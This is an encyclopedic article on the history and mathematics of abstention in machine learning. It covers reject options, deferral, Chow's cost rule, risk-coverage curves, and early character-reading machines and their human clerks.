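# Learning to defer and reject: the history of abstention as a safety mechanism in machine learning

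## What it means for a classifier to abstain

In machine learning, abstention means that a model gives no answer of its own for some inputs, usually because its answer would have a high chance of being wrong. For example, a postal machine that cannot read a smudged code drops the envelope into a tray for a clerk, and a diagnostic program passes an unclear scan to a radiologist. The idea is older than most of the field. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out how a machine reading badly printed characters should trade errors against rejections. Statisticians, learning theorists and neural-network researchers took up the idea in turn, and recent work often presents it as a safety measure. Rabanser (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, attributes its spread in high-stakes fields to the "actionable safeguard" it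 adds to a model's accuracy.

### Probabilities and confidence scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A digit reader, for example, takes a scanned image and outputs one of ten digits. A classifier learns from training data, a collection of inputs labeled with their correct classes.

The posterior probability of a class is the probability that it is the correct class, given the input. For a handwritten 9 with a carelessly closed loop, the posteriors might be 0.6 for "9", 0.4 for "4" and zero for everything else. Choosing the class with the highest posterior gives the fewest errors in the long run, and that posterior is the probability that the choice is correct, here 0.6.

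Outside textbook problems, nobody knows the true posteriors. A neural network that classifies digits typically produces ten numbers that add up to one, and engineers treat them as estimates of the posteriors. The largest often serves as the confidence score, a number that ranks predictions from most to least likely to be right. A confidence score need not be a probability. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) also lists the distance between an input and the boundary separating two classes, and the amount of disagreement among several models that vote on the same input.

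When a score is meant to be a probability, it is well calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Among all predictions with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted number before converting them into probabilities, which makes the scores less extreme without changing which class ranks first.

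### Predictor, rejector and a hundred cases

A model that can abstain has two parts. The predictor chooses an answer, and the rejector decides whether the answer goes out. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write them as a pair (f, g). For an input x, the model outputs f(x) if g(x) = 1 and rejects if g(x) = 0. (Their general definition also allows g to take values in between, so that the model rejects with some probability.) Two quantities then describe how the pair behaves:

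coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here E is the average over all the cases the model will meet, Y is the correct class, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a model receives 100 cases. Its probability of being right is 0.99 on 60 of them, 0.9 on 25, and 0.6 on the remaining 15. If it answers every case, the expected number of errors is 60 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.4 = 0.6 + 2.5 + 6.0 = 9.1. About two thirds of these errors come from the last 15 cases. If a rejector withholds the model's answers on those 15, the expected number of errors falls to 3.1 among the 85 answers given.

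| Cases answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| The 60 easy and 25 middling ones | 85% | 3.1 | about 3.6% |
| The 60 easy ones | 60% | 0.6 | 1.0% |

The rows are three points on a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. Some papers instead plot accuracy against the share of rejected cases, which gives the same information.

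The curve also shows that preventing each further error takes more rejections. The first 15 rejections prevent six errors, or one for every 2.5 rejections. The next 25 prevent only 2.5 errors, or one for every ten rejections, because the model would have answered the other 22.5 inputs correctly. A model that rejects every input makes no errors but also gives no answers, so a low selective risk means little unless the coverage is also known.

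Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe three ways to choose a point on the curve. A designer can cap the selective risk and maximise coverage. In their example, the model answers 85 cases when the cap is 4%. A designer can also set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk, or assign each rejection a fraction of the loss of an error and minimise the total loss, which is the setting of Chow's rule. Practical specifications are often blunter. *Introduction and Examples*, the opening chapter of Ripley's 1996 textbook on pattern recognition, describes a hypothetical Zip code reader that must reject fewer than 2% of items and misread fewer than 0.5% of the rest.

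A poorly calibrated classifier can still reject the right cases first. Suppose the model in the example is overconfident, with scores of 0.999, 0.97 and 0.85 where the true chances are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6. The order of the cases is unchanged, so the model still rejects the same 15 first and the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that an accurate ranking is often enough. Calibration does matter when the threshold is meant as a probability. A rule to reject everything below 0.8 would catch all 15 hard cases if the scores were calibrated, but it catches none of them here.

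The opposite failure is harder to fix. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.909 to every one of the 100 cases is perfectly calibrated on average, since its scores imply 9.1 errors and it makes 9.1. But identical scores don't separate hard cases from easy ones, and rejecting 15 cases at random leaves the selective risk at 9.1%. Rabanser proves more generally that a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix a bad ranking, however well calibrated the corrected scores are.

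### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can be at risk of error for two different reasons. Ambiguity rejection addresses the first, where the model abstains because several classes are plausible for the input, as with a digit that could be a 9 or a 4. More training data often doesn't help. The classes may overlap in the measured features, so that identical inputs sometimes belong to different classes, or the model may be too simple for the task, like a straight line where the real boundary is curved. Hendrickx and colleagues count both cases as ambiguity, while Ruggieri and Pugnana use the term only for the first, the irreducible randomness that statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty.

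In novelty rejection, the model abstains because the input is unlike the training data. This can happen because the training set has gaps, a sensor has broken, the world has changed since the data was collected, or an attacker has designed the input to mislead the model. Ruggieri and Pugnana give a medical example in which a separate check blocks predictions for patients younger than any in the training set, even if the predictor would not treat those patients as ambiguous cases.

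The distinction matters in practice because most classifiers are equipped for only one of the two. A standard network estimates the probability of each class given the input, but not the probability of the input itself. A digit classifier given the letter B must divide its probability among the ten digits, so it may give 8 a high score. A threshold on that score cannot reliably catch the letter. Catching it requires some measure of how close the input is to the training examples, such as the distance to its nearest neighbours among them.

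The example of the hundred cases leaves this problem out, because the figures 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 hold only if new cases resemble those used to test the model. Most published risk-coverage curves have the same limitation. Unless the test data include unfamiliar inputs, a curve is evidence only about ambiguity rejection.

### Rejection and deferral

Abstention can mean rejection or deferral. Rejection applies a fixed penalty to every withheld answer and does not model what happens to the case afterward. Deferral sends the case to a particular person or model and takes that recipient's accuracy into account. The fallback is whoever or whatever handles a case after the model abstains.

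If the 15 hard cases go to a reader who gets 95% of them right, the reader adds 0.75 expected errors to the model's 3.1, for a total of 3.85, compared with 9.1 for the model alone. But people may also struggle with the smudged characters that a machine misreads. If the reader gets only half right, the reader adds 7.5 errors and the total rises to 10.6, which is worse than never abstaining. The model's coverage and selective risk are the same with either reader. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, similarly objects that deferral rates show "nothing about what happens to deferred cases".

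A system built for deferral would therefore compare the model and the person case by case. It might hand over a case on which the model is 90% reliable if the person is nearly perfect, and keep one on which the model is 60% reliable if the person would do no better. The fallback can also be a second, more expensive model, which Ruggieri and Pugnana treat separately from deferral to people. Engineers can redesign a second model but not a human expert, who may be inconsistent and may have information that no model receives, such as a further medical test.

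Abstaining can itself do harm when a decision cannot wait for a fallback. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite collision detection in cars and aircraft autopilots as examples, and recommend that such systems give their output with an estimate of its uncertainty.

### Three ways to connect the parts

Hendrickx and colleagues sort designs by how information flows between predictor and rejector at prediction time. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor, without using the predictor's output. Engineers can attach it to any existing model, it saves computation by not running the predictor on cases it rejects, and its reasons are easy to inspect. However, it has no information about where the predictor tends to go wrong. Designers therefore use it mostly to detect novelty, which requires only the input and the training data.

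The most familiar design is the dependent rejector, which compares a quantity taken from the predictor, nearly always a confidence score, with a threshold. It handles ambiguity and works with an existing model unchanged. Changing the threshold moves the system along its risk-coverage curve without retraining, but the rejector's decisions can only be as good as the score they are based on.

In an integrated design, the two parts are one model, with rejection as an additional output beside the ordinary classes. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a recent example, a model that answers YES, NO or TBD and is trained on examples in which TBD is the correct label because the evidence is insufficient. The model can then assign probability directly to insufficient evidence, whereas a two-class model could express it only through a weak preference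 between YES and NO. A threshold can still be applied to the model's outputs. One drawback is that somebody must supply the TBD labels. Integrated designs that use a cost of rejection instead avoid this, but changing the cost generally means retraining the model.

The evidence for the integrated design is weaker than its theoretical appeal. In theory it should perform better, because its predictor can concentrate on the cases that will not be withheld. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain comes largely from better answers, with little improvement in the choice of when to abstain. It cites a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues that reached a similar result for classifiers. In the example, raising the model from 0.6 to 0.8 on the hard cases would improve its results at full coverage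 even without a rejector. Many comparisons between designs do not separate these two kinds of gain, although they need to.

### Changing names

Early work on reading machines used the terms "reject" and "rejection rate". Communications engineers have a related term, "erasure", for a received symbol that a decoder marks as unreadable instead of guessing. Statisticians came to prefer "doubt". *Introduction and Examples* lets a classifier report that an example belongs to none of the classes (an outlier) or is too hard to classify (a reject or "doubt" report). These are older names for novelty and ambiguity. The word "doubt" is still used in the manual for the statistics language R, where *k-Nearest Neighbour Classification* describes a setting for the minimum vote needed for a definite decision, "otherwise doubt". The program returns doubtful cases as missing values.

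In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" for what others called classification with a reject option. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, a later paper in the same line, the classifier outputs "I don't know" when it rejects, a phrase now found mostly in work on language models. "Abstention" and "selective prediction" mean nearly the same thing. The term "learning to defer" came into use in 2018, as researchers turned their attention to the fallback, and some authors call the same problem "learning under triage".

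A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon also leaves its user without an answer, but none of these terms covers that behaviour. The chatbot refuses because the answer could cause harm, even though it may be able to answer correctly. A model that never made mistakes would have no reason to abstain, but it would still have just as much reason to refuse harmful requests.

### Main steps by date

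The dates below come from the papers themselves and from the literature reviews in El-Yaniv and Wiener, Hendrickx and colleagues, Ruggieri and Pugnana, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

- 1957: Chow derives the character reader with the fewest errors for a given rejection rate.
- 1970: Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, relates the error rate to the reject rate; Hellman adds a reject option to nearest-neighbour classification.
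- 1993: Dubuisson and Masson treat "distance rejection", for inputs far from every known class.
- 2004: Freund, Mansour and Schapire bound both the error rate and the abstention rate of a voting classifier.
- 2006: Herbei and Wegkamp extend the theory of costly rejection to unknown probabilities.
- 2008: Bartlett and Wegkamp train classifiers for rejection with a convex loss that a computer can minimise efficiently.
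- 2010: El-Yaniv and Wiener define the risk-coverage trade-off and study learners with zero error on the cases they answer.
- 2016: Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri train predictor and rejector together as two distinct functions.
- 2017: Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let a user set the risk level that a trained network must meet with high probability.
- 2018: Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduce learning to defer.
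- 2020: Mozannar and Sontag give a training objective for deferral that leads to the best division of labour when data are plentiful.
- 2026: *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* carries the comparison between thresholds and trained abstention over to language models.

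## Rejected characters and human clerks in early reading machines

Machines were rejecting characters before Chow's 1957 paper gave rejection a theory. VisionBib, an online bibliography of computer vision, dates the paper to December 1957 in *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* and lists it as the "First introduction of Rejection in the classification problem". *Character Sensing As An Input To Machine Translation* (Heasly, 1957) described a reading machine that had already been in field tests for more than a year. Heasly's employer, Intelligent Machines Research Corporation (IMR), had built it to read account numbers from an oil company's credit invoices and punch them onto cards. Keypunch clerks normally did this work, and most early arguments for rejection concerned their wages, while the argument that abstention keeps people safe came later.

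### Strokes and check digits

Each of the oil company's credit customers had a plastic card with an account number in raised digits, which left a carbon image on the invoice. The typeface built every digit from bold line segments. Any two digits differed by at least two segments, so that a fault in one segment would show up as an error instead of producing a different digit. On a pocket calculator's display, by contrast, an 8 becomes a 0 if its middle segment fails.

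The machine's scanner repeatedly swept a vertical line across the invoice as it moved past. A vertical stroke produced one long pulse, and a stack of horizontal strokes produced several short pulses in each sweep. A circuit identified the character's strokes from the pulses and their position. It accepted a digit only if all of that digit's strokes were present and all other strokes were absent. Heavy printing could add a stroke and light printing could drop one, but either fault alone left a pattern that matched no digit. In Heasly's words, the machine "avoids a mistake by refusing to commit itself". Two faults in the same character could still produce the pattern of a different digit, causing the machine to misread the character.

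A rejected digit was also recoverable, because the last digit of the account number was a check digit calculated from all the others. The oil company used an IBM scheme, but a simpler one shows the principle. Suppose the check digit brings the sum of all ten digits to a multiple of ten. The digits of 417025386 add up to 36, so the check digit is 4. If the machine rejects the 7, it leaves that column empty, and the other nine digits add up to 33. Only a 7 brings the total to a multiple of ten, so the circuit inserts a 7 in the empty column.

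Had the machine misread the 7 as a 1, the sum would have been 34. The circuit could then have detected an error but could not have identified the wrong digit. A reject is more useful than an error because it marks the position of the missing digit. The repair works only if the machine rejects a single digit and reads all the others correctly. If it rejects the 7 and also misreads the 1 as a 4, the circuit inserts a 4, and the resulting number passes the check with two wrong digits.

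Many documents had no such protection. Another IMR machine read payment slips on which the telephone number was self-checking but the amount paid was not. Its users compared the total of each batch with a figure they already had, as they had done when clerks punched the cards. Heasly points out that clerks make mistakes too, and that otherwise a machine reading imperfect documents could hardly compete with them. The machine offered volume, handling 100 to 180 cards a minute.

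### An operator for the rejects

Without a check digit, somebody had to look at the paper. Rabinow's patent *Reading machine output controller responsive to reject signals*, filed in November 1960 and granted in April 1965, describes how to bring a person in at the moment of failure. When the machine cannot identify a character, it gives a reject signal, which stops the paper feed and blocks further output. A light or a sound alerts an operator, and a small display shows where the reading failed, with a few characters on either side. The signal also switches on a special typewriter. The operator finds the place on the sheet and types the missing character, and its code goes into the slot meant for the machine's output. A switch then restarts the reader.

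Fast machines do not stop at once, so a few more characters may pass the scanner before the paper halts. The operator can retype those as well, or type the rest of the line and restart the machine on the next line. Because rejects are only occasional, one operator can serve several readers.

Rabinow calls the reasons for a failed reading "inconsequential" to the invention. A smudged 8 and a symbol the machine was never built to read produce the same signal and go to the same typewriter, so the design does not distinguish ambiguity from novelty. It also does not account for how well the operator reads, so it amounts to rejection rather than deferral.

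In the 1962 patent application *Reading machine system with tape output*, Hardy objects that stopping the reader for every reject wastes an expensive machine's time. Hardy's system keeps the reader running and, at each reject, prints a mark on the document, punches a reject code into the output tape and leaves enough blank tape for the whole line. The tape and document then pass through storage loops to a second machine, which stops at each reject code so an operator can fill the gap. Hardy assumes that a person who sees the character in the context of a word will have little or no difficulty with it. The design depends on this assumption, but the patent does not test it.

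### What a reject cost

The National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition*, a 1961 survey by Mary Elizabeth Stevens, calculated how many rejects a buyer could afford. In this calculation, a keypunch operator earned $4,000 a year, and the buyer wrote off the reading machine over five years. The survey assumed that savings on supervision, training and overheads would more than cover the cost of running the machine. Operators would stay on to type the documents the machine rejected.

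Take an office with 50 operators, whose salaries come to $200,000 a year. A $300,000 reader costs $60,000 a year. If it rejects 70% of the documents, the office must keep 35 operators at a cost of $140,000, and the total is again $200,000. The reader therefore breaks even while failing on seven documents out of ten. In general,

break-even reject rate = 1 − (price of reader / 5) / (number of operators × $4,000)

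The formula gives the following rates, which agree with the survey's own table where that table shows an exact break-even.

| Operators before the reader | $100,000 reader | $300,000 reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | never breaks even |
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 50 | 90% | 70% |
| 100 | 95% | 85% |

The survey suggested halving the permitted rates as a safety factor. Even then, a $300,000 reader that rejected 35% of documents would save money for an office with 50 or more operators.

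These rates apply to whole documents, which makes them less extreme than they look. If a document has 50 characters and a single unreadable one causes it to be rejected, a machine that independently rejects 2.4% of characters will reject about 70% of documents. The calculation also assumes that clerks retype rejected documents in full. With a console like Rabinow's, they would type only the missing characters, and the survey reports that several systems then under development had this feature.

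The table gives no cost for misreadings, but the survey links them to rejects. Designers could often set the reject threshold high enough to catch every character so ambiguous that a misreading was likely. The survey therefore suggests that a buyer who could afford many rejects should consider whether accepting them would keep true misreadings to "a negligible level". It adds that machine errors tend to be systematic, such as reading a Q as an O, so they can be checked for systematically. Typists skip lines and swap characters, and catching those errors can require checking everything.

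According to the survey, performance data on working systems was largely lacking. At the Atlantic City Electric Company, an IMR reader reportedly did the work of eight operators in a twentieth of the time, with 2% rejects and "no errors as yet discovered". The survey does not give the number of characters that were checked for errors.

In 1955 and 1956, IBM worked on a document reader called VIDOR (Visual Document Reader). Its developers considered it acceptable to recognize 80% of documents and leave the rest for manual processing. IBM's product planners and marketing staff compared this with punched cards and judged the reject rate too high. The project did not lead to a product. By the survey's calculation, a reader that rejects 20% of documents pays for itself in an office of seven operators if it costs $100,000, and in an office of 19 if it costs $300,000. But that calculation includes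 only the clerks' time spent on rejects, and omits the inconvenience of running a manual process alongside the automatic one.

A reader that rejected much of its input could still be worth using if the workload was large enough. The US Social Security Administration had to key in 57 million lines of information every quarter. In 1965 it received a one-off IBM reader with an acceptance rate of 52 to 55%, and used it until 1977.

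### The 1992 comparison

By the early 1990s the US Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon be able to read handwriting. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports a test that the Bureau organised with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. The test contained 58,646 handwritten digits and about 24,000 letters, each already isolated in its own image. Twenty-six organisations took the test unsupervised and sent in results from more than 45 systems. When the systems had to give an answer for every digit, about half of them misread fewer than 5%.

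Most participants also sent a confidence score for each answer. From these scores the organisers could plot each system's selective risk against its reject rate. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, found that one formula fitted nearly all the digit curves up to a reject rate of 15%:

e(r) = [(e₀ − e_min) · exp(−r/r₀) + e_min] / (1 − r)

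Here r is the share of characters rejected and e₀ is the error rate with no rejects. The constant r₀ sets how quickly rejection removes errors, and e_min represents errors that it does not reach. The fitted constants of two systems, one from the German firm AEG and one from the American firm OCR Systems, give these error rates:

| Digits rejected | AEG | OCR Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
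| 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 15% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

When the systems had to read every digit, OCR Systems' was the most accurate in the test, and AEG's made more than twice as many errors. Once each had rejected a tenth of the digits, AEG's made fewer than half as many errors as OCR Systems', whose confidence scores were almost useless for finding its remaining errors. A buyer who planned to have clerks type the rejected digits would have chosen the wrong system by comparing only their accuracy without rejection.

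Geist and Wilkinson call the process underlying these rejection curves "inherently inefficient". If AEG's system had ranked every error first, it would have reached zero errors after rejecting 3.5% of the digits. In the fitted curve, about 64% of the first rejects are errors. By the time the system has rejected a tenth of the digits, only about one further reject in ten is an error, and clerks retype the other nine unnecessarily. The same pattern held for 23 of 26 systems, although they used very different methods. In *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (1996), Wilson, Geist and colleagues attributed it to most systems behaving as if they were choosing between at most two plausible characters.

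Geist and Wilkinson found that one system seemed to have a much better rejector than the others because 90% of the characters it rejected carried a deliberately impossible label. The label guaranteed that these characters counted as errors before rejection, which made rejecting them look efficient. It did not improve the system's overall performance.

Geist also classified 10,000 of the digits by eye and typed a question mark for those that seemed ambiguous. The error rate was 1.57% when the question marks counted as errors. When those images, 1.22% of the total, were rejected instead, it fell to 0.35%, less than a quarter of the best machine's rate at the same level of rejection. However, Geist was only one reader and was also one of the organisers. People also find it hard to attach a confidence to each answer, so a human reader cannot easily reduce errors further by rejecting more images.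 After comparing people with systems tested after the conference, Wilson and colleagues concluded that machines could make significantly fewer errors than people at commercially viable reject rates.

The curves depended on whose handwriting the machines read. Census Bureau field workers wrote the training digits that NIST supplied, and high-school students wrote the test digits. In a follow-up NIST experiment, a classifier trained on the workers' digits misread 1.7% of other workers' digits but 6.8% of the students'. The students barred their sevens more often, and Kodak cut its digit error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding barred sevens to its training data. A threshold that looked adequate on the workers' forms could therefore have let through far more errors on the students'. Wilson and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on a sample of the real forms separate from the training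 sample, and recalibrating while the system is in use.

Whole words were much harder to read than isolated characters. At a second conference in 1994, systems read written answers from the 1990 census and got between 40% and 80% of the fields wrong. The best system's error rate fell to 6.3% only after it rejected half of the fields. Success on isolated characters in 1992 did not predict success on whole fields.

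Wilson and colleagues judged such systems by much the same calculation as the 1961 survey. Running every form through the machine and typing the rejects had to cost less than typing everything. They reported that machines and clerks together already met this test in applications such as payment processing, and made fewer errors than clerks alone. They considered a system "economically valueless" if a human had to check its every answer.

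## The cost threshold: Chow's rule and its limits

The National Bureau of Standards' 1961 survey put a price on the clerks' time but not on the misreadings. Chow, then at the computer maker Burroughs, had already combined both costs in one calculation in 1957. The paper concerns a machine that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. A read head turned each character into a varying voltage. Worn printing and electrical noise distorted the signal, so one character could look much like another. Designers could reject such signals by rule of thumb, for instance whenever the second-best match came too close to the best. Chow used statistical decision theory to derive the best possible rule. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper and its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

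### Minimum cost, or minimum error

Chow assigns a cost to every combination of a true character and a decision, including the decision to reject. Misreading a character must cost more than rejecting it, and rejecting it must cost more than reading it correctly. For each signal, the machine calculates the expected cost of every decision and chooses the one with the lowest.

In the simplest version an error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. Let m(x) be the largest posterior probability for the input x. Then

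expected cost of answering = 1 − m(x)

expected cost of rejecting = c

Answering is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when 1 − m(x) ≤ c. The machine should therefore answer only if

m(x) ≥ 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, a two-class classifier should never reject if rejection costs more than 0.5, because the larger posterior probability is never below 0.5. With n classes, the limit is 1 − 1/n.

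At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and the rule rejects the 15 hard cases of the hundred in the example. The total cost is 6.1, with 3.1 from the remaining errors and 15 × 0.2 = 3.0 from the rejections, compared with 9.1 for answering everything. Any c between 0.1 and 0.4 leads to the same decisions. At c = 0.05 the rule also rejects the 25 middling cases, which brings the total to 0.6 + 40 × 0.05 = 2.6.

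When some errors are worse than others, choosing the class with the largest posterior does not always minimize expected cost. In Chow's example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9. Suppose reading a 4 as an asterisk costs 0.25, every other mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. If a signal has a posterior of 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for the asterisk, answering "4" has an expected cost of 0.3, while answering with the asterisk has an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The asterisk therefore has a lower expected cost than either "4" or rejection, even though it is probably wrong.

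A buyer may not know these costs but may know how many rejects the clerks can handle. Chow therefore also looked for the rule with the fewest errors at a given reject rate, and found that it is again a threshold on the largest posterior. Any other rule with the same reject rate can answer a case that Chow's rule rejects only by rejecting one that Chow's rule answers. This replaces a case whose largest posterior is at or above the threshold with one whose largest posterior is below it, so it cannot increase the number of correct answers.

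The same paper describes a reader that makes no errors as long as printing defects stay within known limits. It identifies a character only when the signal could have come from no other character, and rejects the rest. Chow suggested using its reject rate to grade the typeface and the printing, since a perfect combination would need no rejects.

### Reading errors off the reject curve

Chow returned to the problem at IBM in 1970 and studied how the error rate and the reject rate change together. He measured both as shares of all cases, so the error rate E is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage.

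Suppose the rejection cost falls from c to slightly less than c. The threshold rises a little, and the machine now rejects a few cases that it used to answer. All of them had a largest posterior just above 1 − c, so each had a chance of about c of being an error. If they make up a share ΔR of all cases, rejecting them removes c × ΔR errors. The slope of the error rate against the reject rate is therefore

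dE/dR = −c

Adding up these small steps gives the error rate at any rejection cost:

E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t dR(t)

Here t ranges over the rejection costs from 0 to c, and R(t) is the reject rate at cost t. The formula contains only reject rates. In the hundred cases, the rule rejects everything while the cost is below 0.01. It starts to answer 60 cases when the cost reaches 0.01, another 25 at 0.1 and the last 15 at 0.4. Multiplying the size of each group by the cost at which the rule starts to answer it, then adding the results, gives 0.6 + 2.5 + 6.0 = 9.1, the expected number of errors with no rejects.

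This was attractive in practice because a machine can count its own rejects, but people have to inspect its answers to find errors. Fukunaga and Kessell, in a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprinted, showed that when the posteriors are exact, this estimate of the error rate is more precise than counting errors in a labeled sample. For two classes and a true error rate of 10%, its variance is less than half as large. It is more precise because each case contributes its probability of error, such as 0.1 or 0.4, instead of being counted only as right or wrong.

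Chow also proved that the selective risk can never exceed c, since no answered case has a chance of error above c. It is usually much lower. One of the paper's illustrations has two equally common classes, each with a single measurement that follows a bell curve of the same width. With the two averages two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give these results:

| Rejection cost c | Cases rejected | Errors as a share of all cases | Selective risk |
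|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| 0.2 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Between the last two rows, the machine rejects another 18.7% of cases to avoid errors on 2.7%, or about seven rejections for each error avoided. For AEG's digit reader in the 1992 test, the slope was about −0.1 once it had rejected a tenth of the digits, so rejecting more would have been worthwhile only if retyping a digit cost less than a tenth as much as misreading one.

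Chow's rule performs only ambiguity rejection. In the bell-curve example, it rejects measurements in a band around the midpoint between the two averages, where both classes are plausible. A measurement far beyond either average is improbable under both classes, but much less so under the nearer one, so the posterior for that class is close to 1 and the machine answers.

In another of Chow's illustrations, two classes overlap in a region where every input has the same largest posterior, two thirds. The rule must therefore treat all these inputs alike. If it answers them, it gets 12.5% of all cases wrong and rejects none. If it rejects them, it makes no errors but rejects 37.5% of all cases. A designer who wants a reject rate between 0 and 37.5% has to randomize which of these inputs the machine answers.

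### Limits on the reject rate

A designer who knows only how often a classifier errs when it must always answer can still put a ceiling on its rejects. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed that

R(c) ≤ E₀ / c

where E₀ is the error rate with no rejects. Every rejected case would have had a chance of error above c, so the rejected cases alone account for at least c × R(c) of the original errors. In the hundred cases, E₀ is 9.1%, and at c = 0.2 the reject rate can be at most 45.5%. The actual rate is 15%. The bound is loose, and once c falls below 0.091 it exceeds 100% and is useless.

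The bound is mainly useful for a machine that can take several independent measurements of the same object. The error rate without rejects then falls exponentially with the number of measurements. The bound implies that the reject rate falls at least as fast, so a machine that can take more measurements soon rejects very few objects.

Hellman and Raviv also limited the errors that remain after rejection. Their bound uses the equivocation I, the average uncertainty about the class, in bits, after seeing the input. For two classes, the error rate is at most I/2 with no rejects, and with rejection it satisfies

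E(c) ≤ I × c / H(c), where H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

If the hundred cases come from a two-class problem, I is about 0.31 bits. The bound is then 15.6% without rejection, compared with a true error rate of 9.1%, and 8.6% at c = 0.2, compared with a true error rate of 3.1%.

Hellman and Raviv point out that erasures in communication theory are also rejections, citing a 1968 paper by Forney on decoding. A receiver can restore an erased symbol from the rest of the message, as the oil company's machine did with its check digit, or ask the sender to repeat the symbol.

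### Votes among neighbors

Chow's rule requires posterior probabilities, but a designer may have only labeled examples. The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new input the class of the most similar training example. With unlimited training data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) added rejection to this rule. The classifier looks at the k nearest examples and answers only if at least k′ of them share a class. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, it answers on a vote of four to one but rejects on three to two. R's minimum-vote setting works in essentially the same way.

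The share of votes for the winning class is a rough estimate of its posterior probability. Tomek (1976), in *A Generalization of the k-NN Rule*, showed that requiring a minimum vote approximates Chow's minimum-cost rule, and worked out which vote corresponds to which threshold.

With few neighbors, the vote share is a crude estimate of the true posterior, so the classifier sometimes answers when it should reject and rejects when it should answer. Suppose an input has a true posterior of 0.6 for one of two classes, and each of its five neighbors independently belongs to that class with probability 0.6. A four-vote minimum nominally sets a threshold of 0.8, so the classifier should always reject this input. But at least four neighbors agree in 42% of such cases, and 44% of the resulting answers are wrong. If both probabilities are 0.9 instead, the classifier should always answer, but it rejects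 about 8% of the time.

### When the posteriors are estimates

Chow's optimality proofs assume exact probabilities. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) adds that estimating the probability of each class is harder than telling the classes apart. Classification requires only finding the class with the largest posterior probability, while Chow's rule also requires the value of that probability.

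Estimating the error rate from the reject rate becomes unreliable when the model's probabilities are wrong. The overconfident model described earlier, with scores of 0.999, 0.97 and 0.85, has a reject curve that implies about 3 errors in a hundred cases, but the true number is 9.1. Fukunaga and Kessell also found that the reject rate gave too low an error rate in bell-curve problems when they estimated the parameters from data. The quality of the estimate depended on the number of training examples per measured feature. They proposed statistical tests that compare the predicted reject curve with the observed one. Such a test can expose a wrong model without labeled data, but a model that passes may still be wrong about which inputs are difficult.

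The rule also stops being optimal when the posteriors are estimated inaccurately. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) considered two overlapping classes whose estimated posteriors are accurate where the classes are well separated and inaccurate where they overlap. The estimates are too high on one side of the overlap, so the classifier answers cases it should reject, and too low on the other, so it rejects cases it should answer. Raising the single threshold corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse, and lowering it does the reverse.

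Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. Suppose that when a model answers A with a score of 0.85, it is right only 70% of the time, and when it answers B with a score of 0.75, it is right 90% of the time. With c = 0.2, Chow's threshold of 0.8 accepts these A answers and rejects these B answers, when it should do the opposite. Thresholds of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B correct both errors.

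Fumera and colleagues cite an internal report from their university for a proof that, at any reject rate, some set of class thresholds gives accuracy at least as high as that of Chow's rule. Class thresholds can always match Chow's rule, because setting them all to the same value reproduces it. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy the extra thresholds add in practice.

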